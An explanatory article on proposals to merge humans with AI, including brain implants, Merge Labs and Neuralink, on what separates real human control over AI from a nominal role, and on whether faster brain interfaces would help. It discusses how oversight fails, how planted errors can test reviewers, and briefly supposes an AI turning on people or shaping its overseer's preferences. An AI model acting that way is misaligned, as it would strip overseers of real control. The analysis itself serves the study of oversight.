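# What proposals to merge humans with AI would mean for human control

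## What do people mean by merging humans with AI?

Merging humans with AI means joining people and artificial intelligence closely enough that they think or act together, and in the boldest versions as a single mind. The proposals include brain implants, headsets that read brain activity through the skull, software that a person uses as part of their own thinking, and copying a whole mind into a computer. People in Silicon Valley call the prospect "the Merge". Some supporters mainly want the extra abilities. Others, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have presented a merger as the best way for people to live with machines more intelligent than themselves.

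### From symbiosis to the Merge

The idea is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) proposed a "very close coupling" between people and computers. He took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes relationships like that of the fig tree and the one kind of insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the fig, so each species needs the other. Licklider supported his proposal with a log of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, for example, he spent several hours converting the figures to a common measure, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

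Licklider wanted to hand that preparatory work to computers. People would set the goals, "at least in the early years", and would also form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The machine would run simulations, test models against data, plot graphs and, where the statistics allowed, make a first evaluation of a suggested course of action. He contrasted this with the large automated systems of his day, in which the operators mostly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He also expected the partnership to end, because machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. He allowed perhaps 15 years for using the symbiosis before then, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

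Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, started from the individual worker. His report for the US Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), treated a person and their tools as one system that engineers could study and improve. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Neither his proposals nor Licklider's required surgery. Licklider listed obstacles in computer memory, programming languages, input and output equipment, and ways for many users to share one expensive machine.

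Later writers made the union more literal. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in books published in 2005 and 2024, projected that humans and machines would merge by 2045, according to R&D World. Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, describes the mind as already having two layers. He said on a podcast, as Inverse reported, that the limbic system drives impulses, while the cortex supplies the intelligence and tries to control the limbic system. Musk would add a third layer of digital superintelligence, far more intelligent than the cortex but at peace with it. He said in Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* that phones, computers and watches already form such a layer. He thinks its connection to the brain is too slow.

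Tim Urban tried to explain what the third layer would feel like in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 Wait But Why article based on interviews with Musk. In a passage that niplav quotes in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), a person whose AI had solved a problem would think "I got it", much as a hungry person thinks "I'm hungry" without thinking about the limbic system. Disagreeing with the AI would feel like arguing with oneself.

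Altman used the term more loosely in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He argued that the merge had begun some years earlier, because phones, social media feeds and search engines already steered what people did, felt and thought. It could continue in several ways. People might plug electrodes into their brains, or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict. In the alternative he pictured, humanity would start up digital intelligence, as a small program starts up a computer, and then fade away.

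### Merge Labs

In January 2026, Merge Labs, a company formed to pursue Altman's idea, launched publicly with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* described the months of quiet preparation before the launch. Altman, acting in a personal capacity, co-founded the company with Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, who worked with him on the identity-verification project World, and three researchers: Mikhail Shapiro of Caltech, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman of the nonprofit Forest Neurotech. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* ranked it second only to Neuralink in funding among American brain-computer interface efforts.

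The founders want to reach far more neurons than present implants do, with much less surgery. Today's most aggressive implants go a few millimetres into the brain, and their electrodes detect only nearby neurons. Ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of tissue and, according to Norman, still resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre. Ultrasound alone gives a poor view of what individual cells are doing, so Merge Labs plans to put proteins into the neurons that would make their activity easier to detect. The first device might rest on the dura, the membrane that protects the brain, and a later one might sit outside the head.

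Most of this does not exist in a usable form. The founders have not disclosed how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory assumed that a gene therapy would carry them, but pointed out that no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania expects the work to take many years. Merge Labs will begin with medical trials and hopes to sell to the general public eventually. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI promised to collaborate on AI models for the research. It expects such interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals.

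### The technologies in plain words

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain, sending signals into it, or both. Surgeons place invasive BCIs inside the skull or the brain's blood vessels. Noninvasive BCIs work from outside the body, most often by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity at the scalp.

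Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. According to *The Merge*, Vance's profile for *LIFE* magazine, a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that directs movement. When Arbaugh thinks of where he wants a cursor to go, a decoder moves it there. A decoder is software that turns recorded brain activity into words, movements or commands. The device sends Arbaugh's intentions out to a computer and puts no thoughts in, so Vance's description of AI "fused right into his brain" overstates what it does.

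Scalp, fat and skull blur the signal for any sensor outside the head, while electrodes inside it give a sharp picture of a very small area. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes cover at most 0.001 percent of the brain, which is enough for moving a cursor but of little use for following thoughts spread across the whole brain. Aleph has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it is developing ultrasound that works through the intact skull. In June 2026 it published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain. Several other young companies also want to avoid surgery. Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) reported that Bridge Neurotech had raised $13.5 million for an ultrasound BCI. Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense. Users of its planned device would inhale nanoparticles through the nose, according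 to Oreskovic's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

Some forms of merger don't physically alter the brain. An exocortex consists of external AI tools that a person directs and uses as a working part of their own thinking, which makes it the closest descendant of Engelbart's programme. An AI advisor recommends what to believe or do and leaves the person to accept or refuse. The same chatbot can be an exocortex when a lawyer has it look for counterexamples to an argument she is drafting, and an advisor when she asks it whether her client should settle. Many such tools can now also work as AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps without instructions for each step.

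The proposal that goes furthest is whole-brain emulation, which means simulating a particular person's brain on a computer in enough detail that the simulation (also called an upload) would think and act as that person would. Training an ordinary AI system on brain recordings is a different project. Gwern pointed out in *WBE and DRL* that such training aims to imitate an average brain, not any particular person's.

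The table compares the kinds of merging. It includes closed-loop stimulation, in which a device stimulates the brain and automatically adjusts the stimulation based on the brain activity it records.

| Kind of merger | Where the machine's computing happens | From person to machine | From machine to person | What is left for the person to do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive BCI that reads the brain | In the implant and a nearby computer | Signals recorded inside the skull | What the user sees, hears or feels as the device acts | Form the intention, watch the result, correct it | One product on sale in China; others in trials |
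| Noninvasive BCI | In a wearable device and a nearby computer | Weaker or blurrier signals recorded outside the body | The same | The same, usually with fewer commands to choose from | EEG devices on sale; ultrasound devices in development |
| Closed-loop stimulation | Mainly in the implant | Recorded brain activity | Electrical pulses into the brain | Agree to the treatment and its limits; no choice about each pulse | In medical use, for example against epilepsy |
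| Exocortex | On phones, laptops and remote servers | Requests, documents, corrections | Text, images, code, search results | Set the task, direct the work, judge the product | Tools in wide use |
| AI advisor | Mostly on remote servers | Questions and personal details | Recommendations | Accept or refuse | In wide use |
| AI as a third layer of the mind | In an AI system joined to the brain | Thoughts and intentions | Thoughts that feel like the person's own | Unclear; Musk expects the two to reason as one | No working version |
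| Whole-brain emulation | Entirely on a computer | A detailed scan of the brain | Nothing, unless the original person survives to talk with the copy | The copy does the thinking and deciding | No human emulation |

The product on sale is NEO, from the Chinese company Neuracle. Its electrodes rest outside the dura, and patients with spinal cord injuries use it with a glove to regain a hand grasp, according to The Standard's *China approves market launch of brain computer interface medical device*. China approved NEO on 13 March 2026, and a Shanghai hospital performed the first commercial operation on 13 July, according to Liu (2026) in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*. Neuralink is at an earlier stage. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reported that it had worked with more than 30 participants by November 2026, when American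 regulators cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device.

### Three different aims

Two people can favour the same implant for different reasons. Robbo (2021) described three of these reasons in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, adapting a distinction from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

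Robbo's first category is enhancement, which means using the technology to make people more capable. Engelbart's programme belongs here, and Licklider's mostly does too, because his two partners, the human and the computer, remain "dissimilar organisms" with separate jobs. Despite its name, Merge Labs also tends to present its work as enhancement. Its stated mission is "bridging" biological and artificial intelligence to maximise human ability, agency and experience, and Blania talks about people becoming more imaginative and understanding things better. OpenAI, an investor, describes a more natural way for anyone to interact with AI.

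The second aim is to join person and AI into one agent. In a 2016 interview quoted by Robbo, Musk said that if anyone who wanted to merge could do so, the problem of controlling AI would be solved, because "we are the AI collectively". He has also given a political reason for merging, that governments and large corporations should not hold a monopoly on digital intelligence. Neuralink's planned early products were more modest. *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers* (Toh, 2017) reported that Musk hoped to have a treatment for certain severe brain injuries on the market in about four years. Altman shares the second aim in his essay, where he wishes for "one team" instead of two rival species, and so does Kurzweil in his forecast. A more recent supporter, writing in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, finds it hard to see how humanity will keep control of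 the world without a faster fusion of people and machines.

The form this joining would take is much less settled. Robbo found the proposals unclear and unpopular among AI safety researchers. niplav looked for a written account of how a merger would work, found none, and sketched some possibilities. A person might rate possible outcomes through a BCI while the AI searched for ways to reach the best-rated ones. People might take over the part of an AI system that makes long-term plans. Or the person might be able to overrule the AI's choice of action. The person's job would be very different in each case, and Musk's third layer does not clearly match any of these arrangements.

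The third aim, which Robbo called "alignment aid" and made the subject of his post, is to use brain data to teach AI systems what people value. Drawing on conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, he suggested training a model to imitate a person's brain recordings along with their words, or replacing a yes-or-no approval rating with a richer signal of how the person reacted. Someone would first have to work out which signals go with which feelings, and Robbo presented all of this as a sketch. Workshop participants went further in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, proposing to infer a map of human values from a very large collection of brain recordings. Thorsten Zander, who coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for devices that read a user's mental state noninvasively, makes a similar case in the podcast episode *Teaching AI empathy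 using brain signals*.

For this third purpose, a device only has to read brain activity, and Robbo thought existing noninvasive equipment might be good enough. The people who supply the recordings don't have to become more capable or have any further connection with the AI that learns from the recordings.

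## What separates real control from a nominal human role?

The merger proposals would leave people with different jobs, such as rating possible outcomes, making the long-term plans or vetoing single actions. Any of these can sound like being in charge. The same problem arose with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Scholars and policy-makers widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but they had no detailed account of what the phrase meant, so designers didn't know what to build.

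In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that meaningful control takes more than having a human "in the loop", meaning somewhere in the chain of steps that leads to the action. One of their examples is a weapon operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. The weapon may be unable to fire without the operator, but the operator has no information except the light.

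### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of ordinary moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may see every reason to help someone in the street and still be unable to leave the house, because the phobia does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the process is not their own because someone else installed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that run partly through machines, as a merged person's decisions would.

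They arrive at two requirements. One, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that if either had been different, its behavior would have changed to match. A run of correct answers doesn't establish tracking, as their example of an image classifier shows. The classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and gave good results, but it relied on the snow that appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

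Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. This condition can fail even when nobody has bad intentions. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody has both kinds of understanding.

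The account deliberately leaves open whose reasons the system should track. They could be those of the user, the designers or the legislators. That may suit weapons policy, but it is too loose for someone who is considering merging with an AI and wants to know whether they personally would still be deciding.

### Four conditions

For that person, real control means that four things are true:

- The outcome depends on the person's choice.
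- The person can judge the choice without relying on the system under judgment.
- The person can refuse in time and at a bearable cost.
- The system did not produce the preferences that the person acts on.

Someone who formally decides has only nominal control if any of these four conditions fails. Each can fail while the other three hold.

Suppose a university uses AI to assess applications. A member of the admissions committee reads every file, forms her own view and rejects several of the system's recommendations. She has plenty of time and faces no penalty for disagreeing, but the office sends out the system's letters anyway. The only thing wrong with her position is that her choice doesn't affect the outcome. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call such powers "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't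 work.

The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had the opposite problem in March 1979, when a stuck valve was letting cooling water drain away. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The outcome depended heavily on their choice, but they could judge the plant only through its own misleading instruments. A separate gauge that stayed accurate when the other instruments were wrong would have helped them, even without a full understanding of the plant.

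A person may be able to refuse what an AI produces but lose too much by refusing. A man who cannot speak without an implant, for example, might hear each sentence it produces, know whether it is what he meant, and be able to switch it off whenever he likes. But switching it off would leave him with no voice, so he will probably accept a lot of wording that he would reject if he had another way to speak. In other cases, the person has too little time to decide. An officer who needs a minute to think would get little use from a veto that expires in two seconds. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, considers soldiers whose brain interfaces connect them to AI. She argues that if the AI proposes a response to incoming missiles, the user must be able to decide in a timely manner whether to carry it out.

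The condition about preferences comes from a philosophical debate over manipulation. Alfred Mele devised a case in which covert psychological manipulation gives a woman named Beth new values. In the version in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), Beth afterwards wants to study and wants to want to study, so asking whether she endorses her desires would not reveal the manipulation. Mele, John Christman and others concluded that autonomy depends partly on a person's history, as Mogensen describes in *Once More Without Feeling*. On this view, two people could have identical minds today but differ in autonomy because someone had manipulated one of them. Christman's 1991 test is whether the person would have resisted the desire if they had paid attention to how it was forming.

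Everyone's values come from somewhere, and philosophers still disagree about why Beth is worse off than someone shaped by genes and upbringing. A test of control over AI doesn't have to settle this, because the person is only supposed to be a check on one particular system. If that system wrote her preferences, consulting her amounts to consulting the system again. Her parents' influence doesn't create the same problem, because she isn't supposed to be a check on them. Influence also comes in degrees, and someone who picked up some of their taste from a music app's suggestions is not in Beth's position. Christman's question of whether they would mind if they saw how it happened is useful here.

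Sterz and colleagues offer a rival list, on which an overseer is effective if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power and knowledge closely match the conditions about outcomes and judgment. Self-control includes being able to pay attention. Their example is someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and that person could not refuse in time either. The larger difference is over motives. Sterz and colleagues define good oversight by whether it reduces risk, so the overseer has to want to reduce it. A fraudster who understands his AI system and directs every step has real control of it, but he would be a bad overseer.

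### Two reviewers with the same record

How often people overrule an AI system is a poor measure of their control over it, because it doesn't show whether they reject the right recommendations. Suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are bad, and that two people each review all of them and reject 10. One reviewer rejects the 10 bad ones. The other picks 10 at random, which catches an average of 10 × 10/1,000 = 0.1 bad ones, and about nine times out of ten catches none.

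Both have a rejection rate of 1 percent. Information theory puts a ceiling on how much their decisions can add to what the AI had already recommended. The unit is the bit, which is the information in one toss of a fair coin. A decision that comes out as "reject" 1 percent of the time carries at most

−0.01 log₂(0.01) − 0.99 log₂(0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits.

The figure is small because anyone could guess "accept" and be right 99 times in 100. It is also the same for both reviewers, even though the careful one uses all 0.08 bits to separate good recommendations from bad and the random one uses none. The acceptance rate alone therefore can't show which reviewer is careful.

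The careful reviewer can be important despite the low ceiling, because bits measure how unpredictable the decisions are rather than their consequences. One of the 10 rejected recommendations might have been to launch a missile. If the AI had made no mistakes that week, the right number of rejections would have been zero.

Planted errors work much better. If an auditor slips in 20 recommendations known to be bad, the careful reviewer should reject all or nearly all of them. Someone who rejects 1 percent at random will reject 0.2 on average, and has about one chance in 700,000 of rejecting five or more. Tracking depends on what the reviewer would have done if a recommendation had been bad, and the auditor tests this by making some of them bad.

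The method works only if the planted errors resemble real ones and reviewers can't spot the test. Somebody also has to know that the planted recommendations are bad, which gets harder as AI systems become more capable than the people who check them. Beth might do very well on such a test, but even a perfect score doesn't show where a reviewer's preferences came from.

### The feeling of control

*Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand* (Bashford and Mehring, 2015) gives reason to be cautious about relying on people's own reports of whether they are in control. In the experiment, 36 volunteers sat at a table wearing EEG caps, with a virtual third hand projected between their own two. The researchers told them that when they imagined the hand closing, the computer would recognise the resulting brain signals and close it. But the EEG was not connected, and the hand closed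 at random on 80 percent of the 100 trials in which the volunteers were supposed to be controlling it.

Most of the volunteers felt that they were in control of the hand. Their median answer was one step below "strong agreement" on a seven-step scale, and only 7 of the 36 gave a neutral or negative answer. When the hand's fingers suddenly appeared to break, with a cracking sound, the volunteers' skin conductance rose much more during the supposed control than in blocks where they imagined the same movement but knew that the interface was off.

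Of 36 people, 29 (81 percent) reported some control when they had none. Even if everyone with a working interface reported control, such a report would multiply the odds that the interface worked by only about 1.24 (1/0.81). An observer who thought there was a 50 percent chance that it worked would move to about 55 percent. The setup was built to produce the illusion, so these numbers shouldn't be applied directly to people who have lived with an implant for months. Bashford and Mehring also left open whether the feeling of control would persist if the hand obeyed only 20 percent of the time.

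The volunteers were told to imagine the movement at every cue for the virtual hand, which kept them from testing whether their thoughts controlled it. If they had deliberately imagined nothing and the hand had closed anyway, they would have had good reason to suspect the trick. A BCI user at home can try this test, but it is harder with a device that predicts well. When a device usually does what its user was about to want, it feels much the same whether it detected the intention or predicted it.

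### Blame without control

Responsibility is also a poor sign of control. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator of a highly automated system who is blamed for a failure they had limited power to prevent. The term compares the operator, who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

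One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, which caused a stall. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point they were pushing in opposite directions. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer treated the angle reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it brought the reading back into range and set off the warning again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

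Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover. But she objects that news reports concentrated on their confusion and gave much less attention to the design, or to the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

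The same thing happened faster in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. She had been looking down shortly before the impact. Federal investigators then reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's self-driving mode had switched off the car's factory-fitted safety features, including automatic braking.

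Elish chose these accidents to explain an idea, and they can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to the software and the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and months of inquiry had passed before the press took up the story. She also grants that automation has made flying much safer overall. A system can work very well even when humans have only a nominal role in it. But a person merged with an AI would be the operator nearest to everything it did, and so the most convenient person to blame.

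### Laws that require a human

Governments have nevertheless built much of their AI policy around keeping a human in the loop. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this as the safeguard that American policymakers are adopting almost by default, in the White House's national framework and in state bills.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan criticized this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. He also found that having a human formally involved lets agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and then blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. He argues that frequent overrides don't show that oversight works, since officials may be overriding the algorithm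 in the wrong cases. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on human overseers who have "many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Sterz and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about individual overseers. They read the research as mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. The two positions are compatible in practice, because Green would allow oversight that is shown to work. An agency could produce that evidence by, for example, testing whether overseers catch planted errors.

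The best-known legal requirement is in the European Union's AI Act. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

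Of the four conditions, Article 14 best covers outcomes, since it requires a real power to override and stop the system. It also addresses judgment, but helping overseers "remain aware" of automation bias falls far short of showing that they can detect errors. Its wording on refusal sets no minimum time and doesn't mention the consequences an overseer might face for refusing. It doesn't address whether the system shaped the overseer's preferences. That omission may be reasonable for software that screens job applicants, but it would leave a gap if regulators relied on the article for a device that talks to its user all day or stimulates the brain.

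The requirement does not yet apply to anyone. High-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

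### One person's control and humanity's

The four conditions concern whether one person controls the AI that works with them. That kind of control doesn't guarantee that humanity as a whole controls AI, or the reverse.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for military advantage. The commander commits a crime but still has meaningful human control, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the commander understands exactly what it will do. People with real control can also cause harm unintentionally. For example, a million investors might each have real control over an AI trading program and together cause a crash.

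A society can also control an AI system in ways that its individual user can't. If a self-driving car keeps to the speed limit over its owner's objections, the legislature that set the limit controls the car in that respect. Musk overlooks this difference between collective and individual control when he hopes that people who merged with AI would be "the AI collectively". Even if every merged person kept perfect control of their own AI layer, they would still disagree with one another and need laws, votes or treaties to settle what the AIs should do together. People who had not merged would need a say as well.

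### When delegation keeps control

People's reliance on doctors and lawyers is a good objection to these conditions. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique or stop the operation halfway through, and may have got most of their ideas about treatment from the surgeon. The patient seems to fail several of the conditions, yet it would be odd to say patients have only nominal control over their medical care.

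Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require steering. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that can swerve the plane in a split second, and pilots normally defer to these systems, though they can override them. The pilots' duty is to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do.

The patient is in a similar position. The four conditions hold for the choice of surgeon and operation, though not for each cut. The operation goes ahead only if the patient agrees. The patient can look at evidence that the surgeon didn't supply, such as a licence, a hospital's results or a second opinion. They can cancel beforehand and change doctors afterwards. And they already wanted to be free of pain before they met the surgeon.

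A person who hands decisions to an AI advisor can keep control on the same terms, and may get better decisions, but the terms are harder to meet. A second opinion from another AI system is worth less if both systems were trained on much the same data. Leaving the advisor also gets harder over time if the person loses the ability to manage without it (deskilling). And an advisor that someone consults every day has far more opportunity to change what they want than a surgeon who sees them a few times.

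Choosing freely at the start is not enough for real control either. Philosophers who write about tracing often use the example of a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. But that choice didn't give him control of the car when it crashed. Much the same is true of someone who freely hands their decisions to an AI and later cannot take them back. They may be responsible for what the AI decides, but they don't control it.

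## Would a faster connection to the brain let people keep up with AI?

Elon Musk's case for merging with AI is mostly about speed. He told Tim Urban in 2017 that people communicate with computers far too slowly, especially when they are sending information. On a phone, for example, "you're moving two thumbs very slowly". He expected an advanced AI to end up acting without such slow partners, and thought that the more separate it was from people, the more likely it would be to turn on them. With a much faster connection, the AI would be part of the person. The argument, as Wait But Why reported it, has three premises:

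1. Slow communication is what limits people's control over AI.
2. An implant could make that communication much faster.
3. With a fast enough connection, an AI would act as an extension of the person's will.

Musk has since put more weight on people being left behind by AI than on being attacked by it. *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes him as saying that people would be left behind "even under a benign AI", and that an interface would give them "the option to go along for the ride". People can go along for the ride without controlling where it goes, so this version of his argument promises less than control.

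He returned to the subject in an interview with Chinese state television in September 2026. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) reported that he said people communicate at about 100 bits per second at best, while computers exchange trillions. He argued that any technology that speeds people up would better align them with machines, and that without it, an AI talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree. 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) reported that he also conceded present implants fall far short of the rate he wants.

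### How fast people communicate

The best-known estimate is about 10 bits per second, a tenth of Musk's figure. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reached it by asking how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time. They ignored differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, because a reader who has seen "informatio" learns almost nothing from the "n". The typist's rate is therefore

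2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Very different tasks give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a record holder who inspected it for about 5.5 seconds took in 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18. Zheng and Meister also collected some higher figures, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "10 bits per second" is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

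Estimates of how fast speech conveys information depend on what one counts. Coupé and colleagues measured 17 languages and found an average of about 39 bits per second, while Bergey and DeDeo estimate only about 13. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) explains that the higher figure is for the sounds of speech and the lower one for the words. Both can be right, because a listener who can predict the next word gains little information from hearing each of its sounds.

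Researchers also dispute whether such figures cover enough of what the brain does. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including activities such as walking could give much higher rates, Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reported. Matt Angle of the implant maker Paradromics calculated one such rate in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He imagined tracking 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, ten times a second. Describing the body's posture would then take 14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

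The lower figures are the relevant ones for control over AI, because deciding whether to approve an AI's plan takes deliberation, which the reflexes that keep people upright can't do.

### What implants have achieved

In the autumn of 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second for cursor control and said that most people without a movement disability are slower (Jin, 2026, *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*). Neuralink's figure for able-bodied people using a mouse is 8 to 10 bits per second, and one of its participants passed 10 in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

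Researchers usually calculate such rates from a test in which the user selects randomly chosen squares on a grid. If the grid has 900 squares, each correct selection is worth log₂(900) ≈ 9.8 bits, so 11.32 bits per second would mean about 1.15 correct selections a second, after a deduction for mistakes. Because the squares are random, the software can't improve the score by predicting the user's choices, as it could with English text. The typist's 10 bits and the implant's 11 are therefore close partly by coincidence, because the two tests work differently.

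Matching a mouse is an enormous gain for a paralysed person, but for Musk's second premise to hold, an implant must do much better, because people with working hands can already use a mouse. In 2017 he expected people without disabilities to be able to use implants in about eight to ten years. That period is nearly over, and Neuralink is still testing its device in patients. Some of its recent progress has made the device more convenient. After training a model on recordings from more than 50,000 hours of implant use, Neuralink cut calibration for some participants from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week.

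Angle's company, Paradromics, claims more than 200 bits per second for its implant, which it says is 10 to 20 times the rates in human trials of the Neuralink and BrainGate devices. Paradromics (2026) reported averages of 202 and 230 bits per second from two sheep, measured by playing sounds and working out from activity in the auditory cortex which sound each sheep had heard. This shows that the hardware can carry a lot of information out of a brain, but the sheep weren't choosing what to send, so it doesn't show that anyone could do so at that speed.

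### Whether the limit is in the thinking

Before Neuralink existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted the value of a faster connection. In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from ordinary devices, without brain surgery. The eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. People are limited by how quickly they can make sense of the data, so sending in more would help little unless someone also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it. As niplav notes, the chapter is about whether BCIs could produce superintelligence and doesn't cover whether the result would be safe, so it bears on Musk's first two premises but not on his third.

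Zheng and Meister provide some evidence for Bostrom's view. People who solve a Rubik's Cube blindfolded spend about as long studying it beforehand as turning it, whereas they should spend much longer turning it if slow hands were the main obstacle. Even chess grandmasters consider lines of play one at a time, though they would gain a great deal from examining several at once. Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich inner life that a faster connection would let them express. They suggest that people feel able to do about a thousand things in the next second because they could do any one of them. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and say that he could use a telephone instead.

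Angle has a commercial reason to reject this conclusion, but he largely accepts it. He writes that a human rate of 10 to 50 bits per second seems to upend the idea that people are limited by their input and output. He defends high-capacity implants for other reasons. An implant may need a detailed recording to pick out one simple choice, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. He also thinks that paralysed people want to feel themselves moving, which a robot that pours beer into their mouths on command would not let them do.

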